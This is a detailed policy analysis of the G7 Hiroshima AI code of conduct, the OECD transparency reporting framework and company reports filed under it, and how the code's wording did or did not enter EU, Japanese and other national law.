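Critics call the code a lowest common denominator, according to the think tank CEPA. Boling expected the process to produce little beyond "statements of high-level principles with limited value". The lawyers Schildkraut and Millar (2024) express similar doubt in their title, *The Illusion of International Consensus*. The criticism is a little unfair to the code's list of risks, which is longer than the American list. The criticism is much more justified on enforcement, where the members agreed only to "develop proposals" for monitoring.

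Vagueness and weak enforcement also make each other worse. Courts and regulators gradually clarify vague words in laws, such as "reasonable", by deciding cases. Nobody decides cases under the Hiroshima code, so "substantial risks" is no clearer now than in 2023. The G7 could have clarified the wording itself, since it called the code a living document and promised to review it. But *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, still carried the 2023 wording in September 2025.

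### The Friends Group

Japan also wanted countries outside the G7 to support the code. On 2 May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. According to Fortune (2024), Kishida said the members would work to put the principles and code into practice.

Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined the Friends Group before the end of the year. By May 2025 the group included India but not China or Brazil, according to *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the European Union as members, Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

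Companies and international organisations have their own body, the Partners' Community, which Japan launched at the group's first face-to-face meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025. Early members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank. The community had 26 members in October 2025 and 52 a year later. It is meant to help the governments understand the code and to encourage developers in their countries to report on how they follow it.

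Governments join the Friends Group to support "the spirit" of the process, and they need not pass a law or persuade any company to follow the code. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan at its second Tokyo meeting in March 2026, again on a voluntary basis. Few of the newer members have a company that develops frontier models, so their support does little to change how developers behave. It matters more for Japan's diplomacy, because having 70 members makes it easier to present the code as an international reference point and not just the work of a rich countries' club.

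### Apulia

Italy hosted the G7 leaders in Apulia from 13 to 15 June 2024. Its presidency launched an AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which works with African countries on AI adoption, computing infrastructure and start-ups. The leaders welcomed their ministers' work on a reporting framework for "monitoring" the Hiroshima code, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They did not change the code's eleven actions.

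Companies tested the framework in 2024, the G7 finished it that December, and the OECD put it online on 7 February 2025. It involves less oversight than the word "monitoring" suggests. Of the four options in the Commission's 2023 survey, the G7 chose something close to self-assessment, in which developers describe their own practices and the OECD publishes their answers.

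## The public reports that companies file under the Hiroshima code

The OECD publishes companies' full reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code but does not check their accuracy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all filed reports, while Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have not. The reports describe how a company organises its safety work but rarely show how well that work goes.

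### How the G7 and the OECD built the questionnaire

At Trento in March 2024, the G7's digital ministers promised to develop ways of monitoring the code. Under Italy's presidency, their officials and the OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from companies, universities and campaigning groups. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included large developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that sell AI audits. After the trial, the G7 planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to report the same information twice.

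When the OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, thirteen companies had pledged to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The first deadline was 15 April. Twelve of the thirteen had filed by 23 April, and Amazon followed at the end of October.

### What a company has to answer

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections.

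| Section | Questions | One thing companies explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they test a model before it leaves development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How they limit access to unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Which test results they publish |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether they report incidents publicly |
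| Content authentication | 2 | Whether they use labels or watermarks |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | Which safety research they take part in |
| Human and global interests | 4 | How they support digital education |

Together, the sections cover all eleven actions in the code. Only one question, on whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, takes a yes or no. For the others, companies write as much or as little as they like. Many of the questions also have several parts. The one on security covers model weights, software flaws, how often reviews take place and insider threats, so a company can write at length about the easy parts and skip the awkward one. In their answers to the first question, companies explain how they define "unreasonable risks", a term the G7 left undefined in the code.

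Companies may file if they develop or deploy advanced AI and are based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or another country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. This rule excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Otherwise the OECD lets in almost anyone. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, quotes the OECD's definition of advanced AI, which fits practically any system that turns inputs into predictions, content or decisions (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). Participants include a Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School.

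Each organisation confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that it is from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may privately ask for more information, but they do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Each report appears on the OECD's AI policy website, OECD.AI, with the organisation's name and logo. The OECD calls this listing the "HAIP Brand" and warns that it neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that the company follows the code.

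The OECD can remove a company from the list if it has not reported for more than a year, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts contrary to its report. Since OECD staff do not check the substance of the reports, evidence of a false answer would probably have to come from a journalist, a regulator or an employee. Removal from a list on a web page would be a mild penalty for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

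### The first reports

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. Some sources give 20, partly because the list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, twice, and partly because the Canadian company TELUS Digital filed a twentieth report on 28 May, in time for the OECD's analysis that September. Four more organisations filed in October and November, and the Indian company Infosys filed the 25th report on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now counts all 25 as the first round and states that the 2025 analysis covered them, but five of the reports were filed after the analysis came out.

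Of the first 24 organisations to file reports, nine were Japanese and seven American, by Bogen and colleagues' count. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Most of the big American developers took part, as did phone companies, consultants and software firms that do not train frontier models.

### What the analyses found

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, summarises the first 20 reports by theme. Many of the organisations use red-teaming and AI-assisted tools to look for risks. Developers of highly capable models set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Larger technology firms pay more attention to society-wide risks and use more advanced methods to evaluate them. Most organisations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar marks, according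 to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

When the OECD (2025) published the analysis, it said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the analysis relies on what the developers wrote about themselves. A safer conclusion is that these practices are common enough among large developers that the companies describe them in public.

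The press noticed how much the reports differed. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed this partly to the unstructured form. He also noted that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. That legislation may therefore matter more to some of them than the voluntary code they were reporting on.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, most of them Japanese and four American, and then held a meeting to discuss the results. The researchers proposed a system for scoring or ranking the reports, and participants objected. According to the OECD, participants feared that a ranking would penalise honesty and deter others. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness could score lower than one that hides it. But without comparison, a company with good practices gains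 little from describing them.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and campaigners, and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. About half of the survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. This is a poor result for a document meant to inform the public, especially because the survey went to people who already worked on AI.

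The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Most did not clearly separate existing practices from planned ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Longer reports were not always more informative. According to the study's annex, TELUS Digital filed 43 pages, more than any company except Microsoft, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

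Bogen and colleagues blame both the questions and the companies. Many of the questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies replied that they had a policy but didn't explain it. The big developers, which could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less than smaller firms and referred readers to documents on their own websites.

### How three companies answered on testing

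In the third question of the first section, companies describe how they test a model before it moves beyond development. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before launch and had access to successive versions for several months. OpenAI also named outside assessors, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, and linked to some of their findings on another model, o1.

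Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. The report answers most of the other questions the same way and is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's.

Google wrote more cautiously about outside testers. Just before its answer to this question, it said that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs more evidence on how close a model is to certain critical capability levels.

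OpenAI's answer is the most useful of the three. An outsider could ask METR or Apollo whether they did the work, and could follow the links to their findings. But OpenAI does not explain in this answer what result would have stopped a release. It comes closer elsewhere in the report, where it writes that a model rated "High" on its risk scale needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. GPT-4o was also almost a year old by April 2025, so the example shows little about how OpenAI was testing its newest models.

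Readers can learn from Google's sentence that the company allows itself to use outside evaluators, but not whether it had used any. Anthropic's answer only refers readers to a website, which the company can change at any time, so the report does not preserve what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025. This does not mean that Anthropic tested its models less. It wrote elsewhere in the report that it publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests, or an addendum to one, with each release. Scoring the three companies on this question would mostly measure how much they chose to write. The OECD's rules allowed all three approaches.

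### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more participants, above all small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Model developers, application developers and deployers now see different questions, so a company that only uses somebody else's model does not have to answer questions about training. The questionnaire still has seven sections, but companies now choose some answers from a list and write others themselves, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*. The G7's digital ministers commended the new version on 29 May.

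*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of how large companies disclose AI risks, describes version 2.0 as an improvement. Companies now answer explicit questions about systemic risks and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). But they still do not have to state which risks they face or which safeguard addresses each risk.

The OECD published the first 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026, and its list had 35 reports by 19 November. About two-thirds of the 25 earlier participants filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, apparently, Google. The Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time.

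The new total of 31 organisations provides little information about frontier AI. Nine are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, while no French organisation had filed in 2025. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, which probably explains the increase. Japan had seven participants in both April 2025 and October 2026. The growth therefore came mostly from companies that use AI or build products on it.

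By the end of May, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them were on the list in late November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those missing. Amazon's only report was a year old on 31 October, which is grounds for removal under the OECD's rules.

### What the reports are good for

The framework has no power over companies that choose not to report. A developer with weak safety practices has the least reason to describe them, so the reports probably make the industry look more careful than it is. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the seventeen organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire, fewer than half filed a report.

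Lack of verification is the more serious weakness, because it affects the companies that do take part. Saeri and colleagues describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Publishing the reports probably discourages outright lies, since employees and rivals can read them and expose the company to embarrassment. But it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer wording that nobody can disprove, such as Google's "may". Bogen and colleagues suggest a modest remedy that would not require the OECD to inspect anyone. Each company would state who has audited which parts of its report, when and with what result.

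The defenders have a better case on comparability. Before 2025, nobody could read Fujitsu's and OpenAI's answers to the same safety question on one website. Readers can learn something even from an evasive answer when a competitor has answered in full. The answer options in version 2.0 should make companies easier to compare, although they also make it harder to compare a company's 2026 report with its 2025 one.

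Duplicated paperwork remains a problem despite the G7's early plan to prevent it. The OECD warns that filing a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company that sells in Europe still has to produce whatever the AI Act requires. Anthropic gets round this by writing its explanation once and linking to it each time it is asked. Readers then have to piece together the answer from another website, and smaller firms often have no such website to link to. The form is also complicated enough to need guides. Tokyo College's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026) describes a handbook that University of Tokyo researchers wrote to help companies prepare reports and used at a training event. The Japanese government has also published a guide that explains the questions one by one.

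The Hiroshima Process Action Plan, which the Friends Group adopted in March 2026, addresses some of these problems. It lists voluntary activities for the following year, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*. The OECD, Japan and Thailand are to run workshops on the reporting framework. Egypt, Singapore and companies including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are to help with seminars and practical exercises. Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School are to study how the framework fits with national rules. The study could reduce duplication if governments act on it, and the workshops may make the framework better known, but neither would make the answers more reliable.

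Smaller firms may gain more from the framework than the public does. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. A small supplier can also show its report to customers who want to know how it handles risk. The evidence for these benefits comes from organisations that chose to take part, and some small firms treated the report partly as advertising.

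Supporters hope that voluntary reporting will gradually become a norm. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* compares the framework to the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary arrangements became reference points for everyone. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a network that ignores the internet's technical standards cannot exchange data with the others, while a developer that ignores the OECD's questionnaire can still sell its models.

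Climate reporting is a closer precedent. Saeri and colleagues write that companies first published emissions figures in inconsistent formats, then received common recommendations in 2017, and later faced legal requirements in some countries. When Britain made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers. The voluntary reports had given regulators a vocabulary and a format to build on, but the cut came after reporting became mandatory. G7 governments could give the AI reports some of the same force without a new law, for instance by considering them when buying AI systems, as Bogen and colleagues recommend. In October 2026 the digital ministers only listed the framework among the existing work they could draw on.

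## How the Hiroshima code did and did not enter national law

The Hiroshima code's wording appears in binding legislation in only one place, a list of risks in the introduction to the European Union's AI Act. Japan cites the code in its official guidelines for companies. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published their own texts on advanced AI before the code or on the same day, so they cannot have based those texts on the finished version.

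The G7 never promised to turn the code into law. It asked developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and added that jurisdictions could implement it in their own ways. This makes the code's influence hard to detect, because most members were already working on AI rules in 2023 and would have ended up with some similar ones anyway. The best evidence comes from comparing the dates and exact wording of the code and national rules.

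### A missing comma in the AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, including France, Germany and Italy. It opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, explains which dangers the most capable models may pose and lists a number of risks that "international approaches" have identified.

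The EU recital lists all seven risks from the Hiroshima code, in the same order and mostly in the same words. The last is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have come up with "an entire domain activity" independently, because it is not normal English. The White House commitments of July 2023 refer to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but the G7 code mistakenly omits the comma after "design". The recital omits it too, so the EU's drafters must have worked from the G7 text and not from the American one.

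The recital omits the G7's remark about the defensive uses of cyber capabilities and puts another risk at the front of the list, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase comes from the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, which is why the recital refers to "approaches" in the plural.

The G7 published the code on 30 October 2023. Four weeks later Spain, which was chairing the EU governments' negotiations, circulated draft rules for general-purpose models in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft required developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but its section on these models did not list the risks. The final law, published in July 2024, included a list, so the drafters probably copied it from the code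 in the intervening months.

The comparison does not show who wrote the words first. The EU took part in the G7 negotiations, and its officials may have drafted the chain-reaction clause there and then reused it at home. If so, the EU tried out its own wording at the G7 rather than taking it from there.

Without the code, the AI Act would almost certainly still have contained the duty, and probably a similar list of dangers, though without the mention of a chain reaction. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for binding requirements on foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, three months before the G7 ministers published their first list of possible principles. The drafters could also have found a list of dangers elsewhere, for example in the White House commitments or the Bletchley declaration. They were evidently aware of American policy, since the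 November draft used the same threshold of training compute, 10²⁶ operations, as a US executive order from the previous month.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The first level applies to nearly all of these developers, and a stricter level applies to those whose models pose systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

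| Subject | Hiroshima code | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and independent external tests | Evaluation, including adversarial testing, of models with systemic risk |
| Incidents | Share information with authorities "as appropriate" | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
| Security | Protect model weights, servers and data | Protect models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure |
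| Public information | A report with each significant release | A public summary of the training content |
| Copyright | Safeguards encouraged | A policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Marking AI content | Where technically feasible | Machine-readable marks, as far as technically feasible |

Most of this overlap comes from parallel development. The Parliament's 2023 version already required developers to test for and reduce risks with the help of independent experts, keep technical documentation, protect their models against attack and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. On the day the G7 published the code, the European Commission presented it as an international complement to the AI Act. Two weeks earlier, in an announcement carried by EU Reporter, a commissioner had claimed that the principles of the AI Act were inspiring international approaches.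 A commissioner has reason to praise an EU law, but the order of events supports this claim at least as well as the opposite claim, that the code inspired the Act.

The code calls for more public reporting than the Act requires. Under the Act, developers prepare detailed technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but the public sees little beyond the training summary. The Act also has no counterpart to the code's broad actions on safety research and global problems, probably because a regulator could not easily tell whether a company had complied.

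Laura Caroli, who worked on the negotiations for the European Parliament, sees the influence differently. In CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, she writes that the AI Act "is inspired by" the Hiroshima code, though she does not name the provisions. Her statement is clearly right about Recital 110, but it goes too far as a description of the whole Act, because the Commission proposed the law two years before the Hiroshima summit.

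### An argument against binding rules

In November 2023 three G7 members, France, Germany and Italy, tried to use the code to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the EU's AI Act. In a joint paper, which Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces in full, they opposed "untested norms" for these models and proposed codes of conduct, which could follow the Hiroshima principles. The only compulsory element would be a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem.

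France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. The Hiroshima code let them present self-regulation as something that all the G7 leaders, including the president of the Commission, had just endorsed. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* also reported that the three countries wanted a European body to draw up guidelines, so they accepted some oversight.

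The three countries lost on the main points. The final Act has binding duties and stricter rules for the most capable models, which they had specifically opposed. But it also allows developers to demonstrate compliance through codes of practice. Spain's draft of 28 November contained this idea, along with an instruction to take "international approaches" into account when writing the codes, which stayed in the final law. The timing suggests that the joint paper helped to shape this compromise, though the Spanish negotiators may already have been planning something similar. If so, the Hiroshima code made EU law a little more flexible, which is not the effect people usually hope a voluntary code will have on legislation.

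### The 2025 Code of Practice

The Act's duties are brief, and much of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people attended the first meeting. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk.

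The safety chapter replaces many of the Hiroshima code's vague phrases with procedures. Signatories define levels of risk in advance and decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they release it. They give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. In most cases they must also bring in independent outside evaluators. After a serious incident, they have two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

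Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into corporate networks without human help. Under the Hiroshima code, it could decide for itself whether to tell anyone. As a signatory of the European code, it would have to compare the finding with the risk levels it had set, hold the model back if the risk was unacceptable, and explain its decision to the AI Office. The company would still choose the levels, so the EU has only partly solved the problem of developers judging their own risks. But the AI Office would know what the levels were and could challenge them.

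Little of this detail can have come from Hiroshima, because the G7 code has nothing comparable. The safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2023 and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are closer models, as they all use thresholds of danger. The copied risk list did have some effect, since the types and sources of risk in the first draft were, according to CSIS, "already hinted at in recital 110". The final chapter singles out four risks for special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It does not single out the chain reaction on the G7's list.

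The companies' behaviour shows how much the legal background matters. xAI has never filed a report under the Hiroshima code, but in 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the European one. Both codes are voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign the European code still has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta took that route and signed none of the three chapters.

The main dates for the AI Act are now as follows:

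- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- 2 December 2026: the rule on marking AI-generated content began to apply to systems that were on the market before August 2026.
- 2 August 2027: models released before August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk uses of AI apply, first to stand-alone systems and then to AI built into regulated products.

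The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The date for older models comes from *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the original Act's dates for high-risk uses (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which are the rules closest to the Hiroshima code.

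### Japan

Japan uses the code more openly than any other member. In April 2024 two ministries published the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which replaced three older sets of guidelines. The new guidelines reproduce the Hiroshima principles for companies that work with advanced AI systems and also refer developers of such systems to the code.

The Japanese parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. It deals mostly with research, computing facilities, skills and a new AI headquarters under the prime minister. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in keeping with the spirit of international norms. The article does not name the Hiroshima process, but the expert panel whose report led to the law had given it as an example of such norms. The government adopted the guidelines in December 2025 and cited the process in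 them.

The Act requires companies to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance and advice, but it cannot fine them. A developer that ignored the Hiroshima code would risk official advice and bad publicity, which is more than it would face in most G7 countries but far less than the penalties for breaking EU law.

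Japan is the clearest case of a member citing the G7 text in its own rules, but it is poor evidence that the G7 changed a member's policy. Japan had favoured non-binding principles since 2016 and would probably have chosen light regulation anyway. The G7 process gave Japan a text backed by the United States and the EU, which it could not have produced alone. The government could then present a law without fines as part of an international approach and not just as a Japanese preference.

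### Canada

Canada published its own voluntary code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023, a month before the G7 finished the Hiroshima code. It covers safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, accountability and reliability. Companies sign it individually, and Cohere and TELUS were among the first. The two codes share several measures, such as testing by outsiders and marking AI-generated content. Canadian officials were working on both at the same time, so either code could have influenced the other.

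The Canadian code was meant to apply only until parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government had introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have imposed duties and fines on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. It left much of the detail to later regulations, and critics complained that members of parliament could not tell what they were voting for.

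After ChatGPT came out, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems to the bill. He gave parliament the wording in November 2023, after the G7 had published the Hiroshima code, but he had announced the plan several weeks before the code came out. The bill died in January 2025, when parliament was suspended after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Canada's temporary code, which was supposed to prepare for the law, remained in place, but the country still had no binding rules for frontier models.

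### The United Kingdom, Italy and Germany

The British government decided in March 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators. On 27 October, three days before the G7 published the Hiroshima code, the government issued a guide to safety practices for frontier AI companies. The guide covers much the same practices as the code, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and marking AI content, but it was written for the Bletchley summit. A new government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and no British statute visibly draws on the code.

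Italy's national AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes and sets rules for AI in health care, employment and the courts. It leaves the duties of general-purpose model developers to the AI Act, even though the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code took shape under Italy's G7 presidency. Germany also relies on the AI Act, and its own legislation is mainly about which authorities should supervise the Act. In both countries, the most visible use of the Hiroshima code is still the joint paper of November 2023, in which they argued for less regulation.

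### The United States

In the American case, influence ran mainly from national policy to the G7, whose drafters reused much of the wording of the companies' July 2023 commitments. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but Congress never passed any.

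President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the same day the G7 published the code, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies give the government information about their largest models. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, its measures to protect the model weights and its red-teaming results.

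The Hiroshima code and Biden's order cover similar risks, but neither can be the source of the other. Biden's administration worked on both. In the order, he told officials to encourage allies to support commitments like those of the American companies, and the Hiroshima code was partly the result of that policy.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Department of Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. The United States remained a party to the G7 texts, and the repeal did not conflict with any of them, because the code had never required governments to regulate. The companies' voluntary commitments remained in place, but no federal official was responsible for enforcing them. The export controls that Washington used against Anthropic in 2026 had a separate legal basis.

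California then went further than the federal government. A state law of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also explain how they take account of international standards. These requirements resemble several actions in the Hiroshima code, but they are closer to the companies' own policies and the European Code of Practice.

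### From a G7 text to a national rule

| Country | Instrument | Link to the Hiroshima code | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, 2024 | Recital 110 copies the list of risks | Binding, but the recital creates no duty |
| EU | Code of Practice, 2025 | Drafters had to consider "international approaches" | Voluntary; helps show compliance with the Act |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business, 2024 | Reproduce the principles and refer developers to the code | Voluntary |
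| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Requires guidelines in keeping with international norms | Binding, without fines |
| Canada | Voluntary code, 2023 | Published a month earlier | Voluntary |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Introduced a year before the Hiroshima process | Never passed |
| UK | Frontier safety guide, 2023 | Published three days earlier | Voluntary |
| Italy | Law 132, 2025 | No visible link | Binding, mostly on other subjects |
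| Germany | AI Act only | Through EU law | Binding |
| US | Company commitments, 2023 | Source of much of the code's wording | Voluntary |
| US | Executive order, 2023 | Published the same day | Binding until January 2025 |

The EU copied the G7's wording, and Japan cited the G7 text. Canada, Britain and the United States made no visible change because of the code. Governments could also have recognised companies' Hiroshima reports as evidence of compliance with the law. This would have given the code weight, since a good report could have saved a company some work with the regulator.

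In a November 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, the Council of the European Union proposed that a developer that did not follow the official code of practice could demonstrate compliance by other means, "including adherence to relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". A company could have argued that the Hiroshima code was such an instrument. The final Act omits this phrase and refers only to "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission could still accept a Hiroshima report as part of a company's evidence, but it is not obliged to.

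In a May 2026 declaration, the G7's digital ministers called the reporting framework "a key multi-stakeholder platform to advance coherence" between different approaches to AI risk. They did not promise that any regulator would accept a Hiroshima report in place of its own paperwork.

Governments can also pass the work to standards bodies. The Hiroshima code encourages this, and the AI Act depends on it, because a company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems, and the first one, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by then, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated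 that month. In the United States, Biden's order gave similar work to the standards institute NIST, whose guidance remained voluntary. None of this work clearly began with the G7, since the Commission first asked for European standards in May 2023, the month of the Hiroshima summit.

### Does the G7 shape the law or record it?

Kirton argues that G7 governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at summits. He bases this on compliance scores, which measure whether governments acted after a summit but not whether they acted because of it. The EU, for example, would score as fully compliant for regulating the risks in the Hiroshima code through the AI Act, even though it had been working on that law since 2021.

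The opposing view, that the G7 mostly records what its members already plan, fits the dates better. The European Parliament's rules, the American commitments and the Canadian code all came before the Hiroshima code, as one would expect with a group that works by consensus. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found a close match between the code and members' own policies, which also supports this view, although members may have adjusted their policies to the code.

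Recording agreed risks in a code can still have modest effects, depending on what each government already wants. Once the G7 had agreed on a list of risks, EU drafters could copy it and the Japanese government could cite it, so both avoided an argument over wording. France, Germany and Italy could use the same code to argue against binding rules. Evidence that the code changed the substance of a member's law would be a government adopting a duty that it had not planned and had no other reason to adopt. There is no clear example in the seven countries or the EU. The Friends Group countries may be a better place to look, because many of them had no AI legislation in 2023 and had more reason to borrow someone else's.

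## Adoption, compute and energy from Kananaskis in 2025 to Paris in 2026

By mid-2025 the G7 was paying more attention to the uses of AI than to its dangers. At Kananaskis in June 2025 the leaders agreed to spread AI through governments and small firms and to find the electricity it needs. Ministers followed up in Toronto, Montreal and Paris over the next eleven months. They produced guides, a network of officials and a vocabulary for open models, but no joint spending on data centres, chips or power. In mid-2026, by contrast, the EU and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced data-centre plans worth up to €105 billion between them.

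### The Kananaskis statement

On 17 June 2025, the G7 leaders issued their statement on AI for prosperity, which made promises on AI in government, small firms, energy and developing countries. An annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, has more detail on small firms. The Logic reported that the United States endorsed the statement even though President Trump had left the summit early.

The leaders were most specific about the use of AI in government. Canada launched a GovAI Grand Challenge and a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to find ways round the obstacles public bodies face in adopting AI. The members also set up a G7 AI Network of public-sector specialists to plan how to expand successful projects and to compile a catalogue of open-source tools for all members. The catalogue could save some money, because one government can often adapt a tool that another has already paid for. On larger spending,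 the leaders only told ministers to "explore strategic investments".

Small firms can rarely afford the chips to run or adapt a capable model, so they depend on rented or public compute. The leaders committed to "sustain investments" in adoption programmes, including help with access to compute, but a government can do that by keeping its spending at the current level. The leaders used even weaker wording in the annex, where they "intend" and "plan" to do things and, on talent exchanges, "expect to encourage" a certain focus. They gave no sum of money and did not offer firms in one country time on another country's computers.

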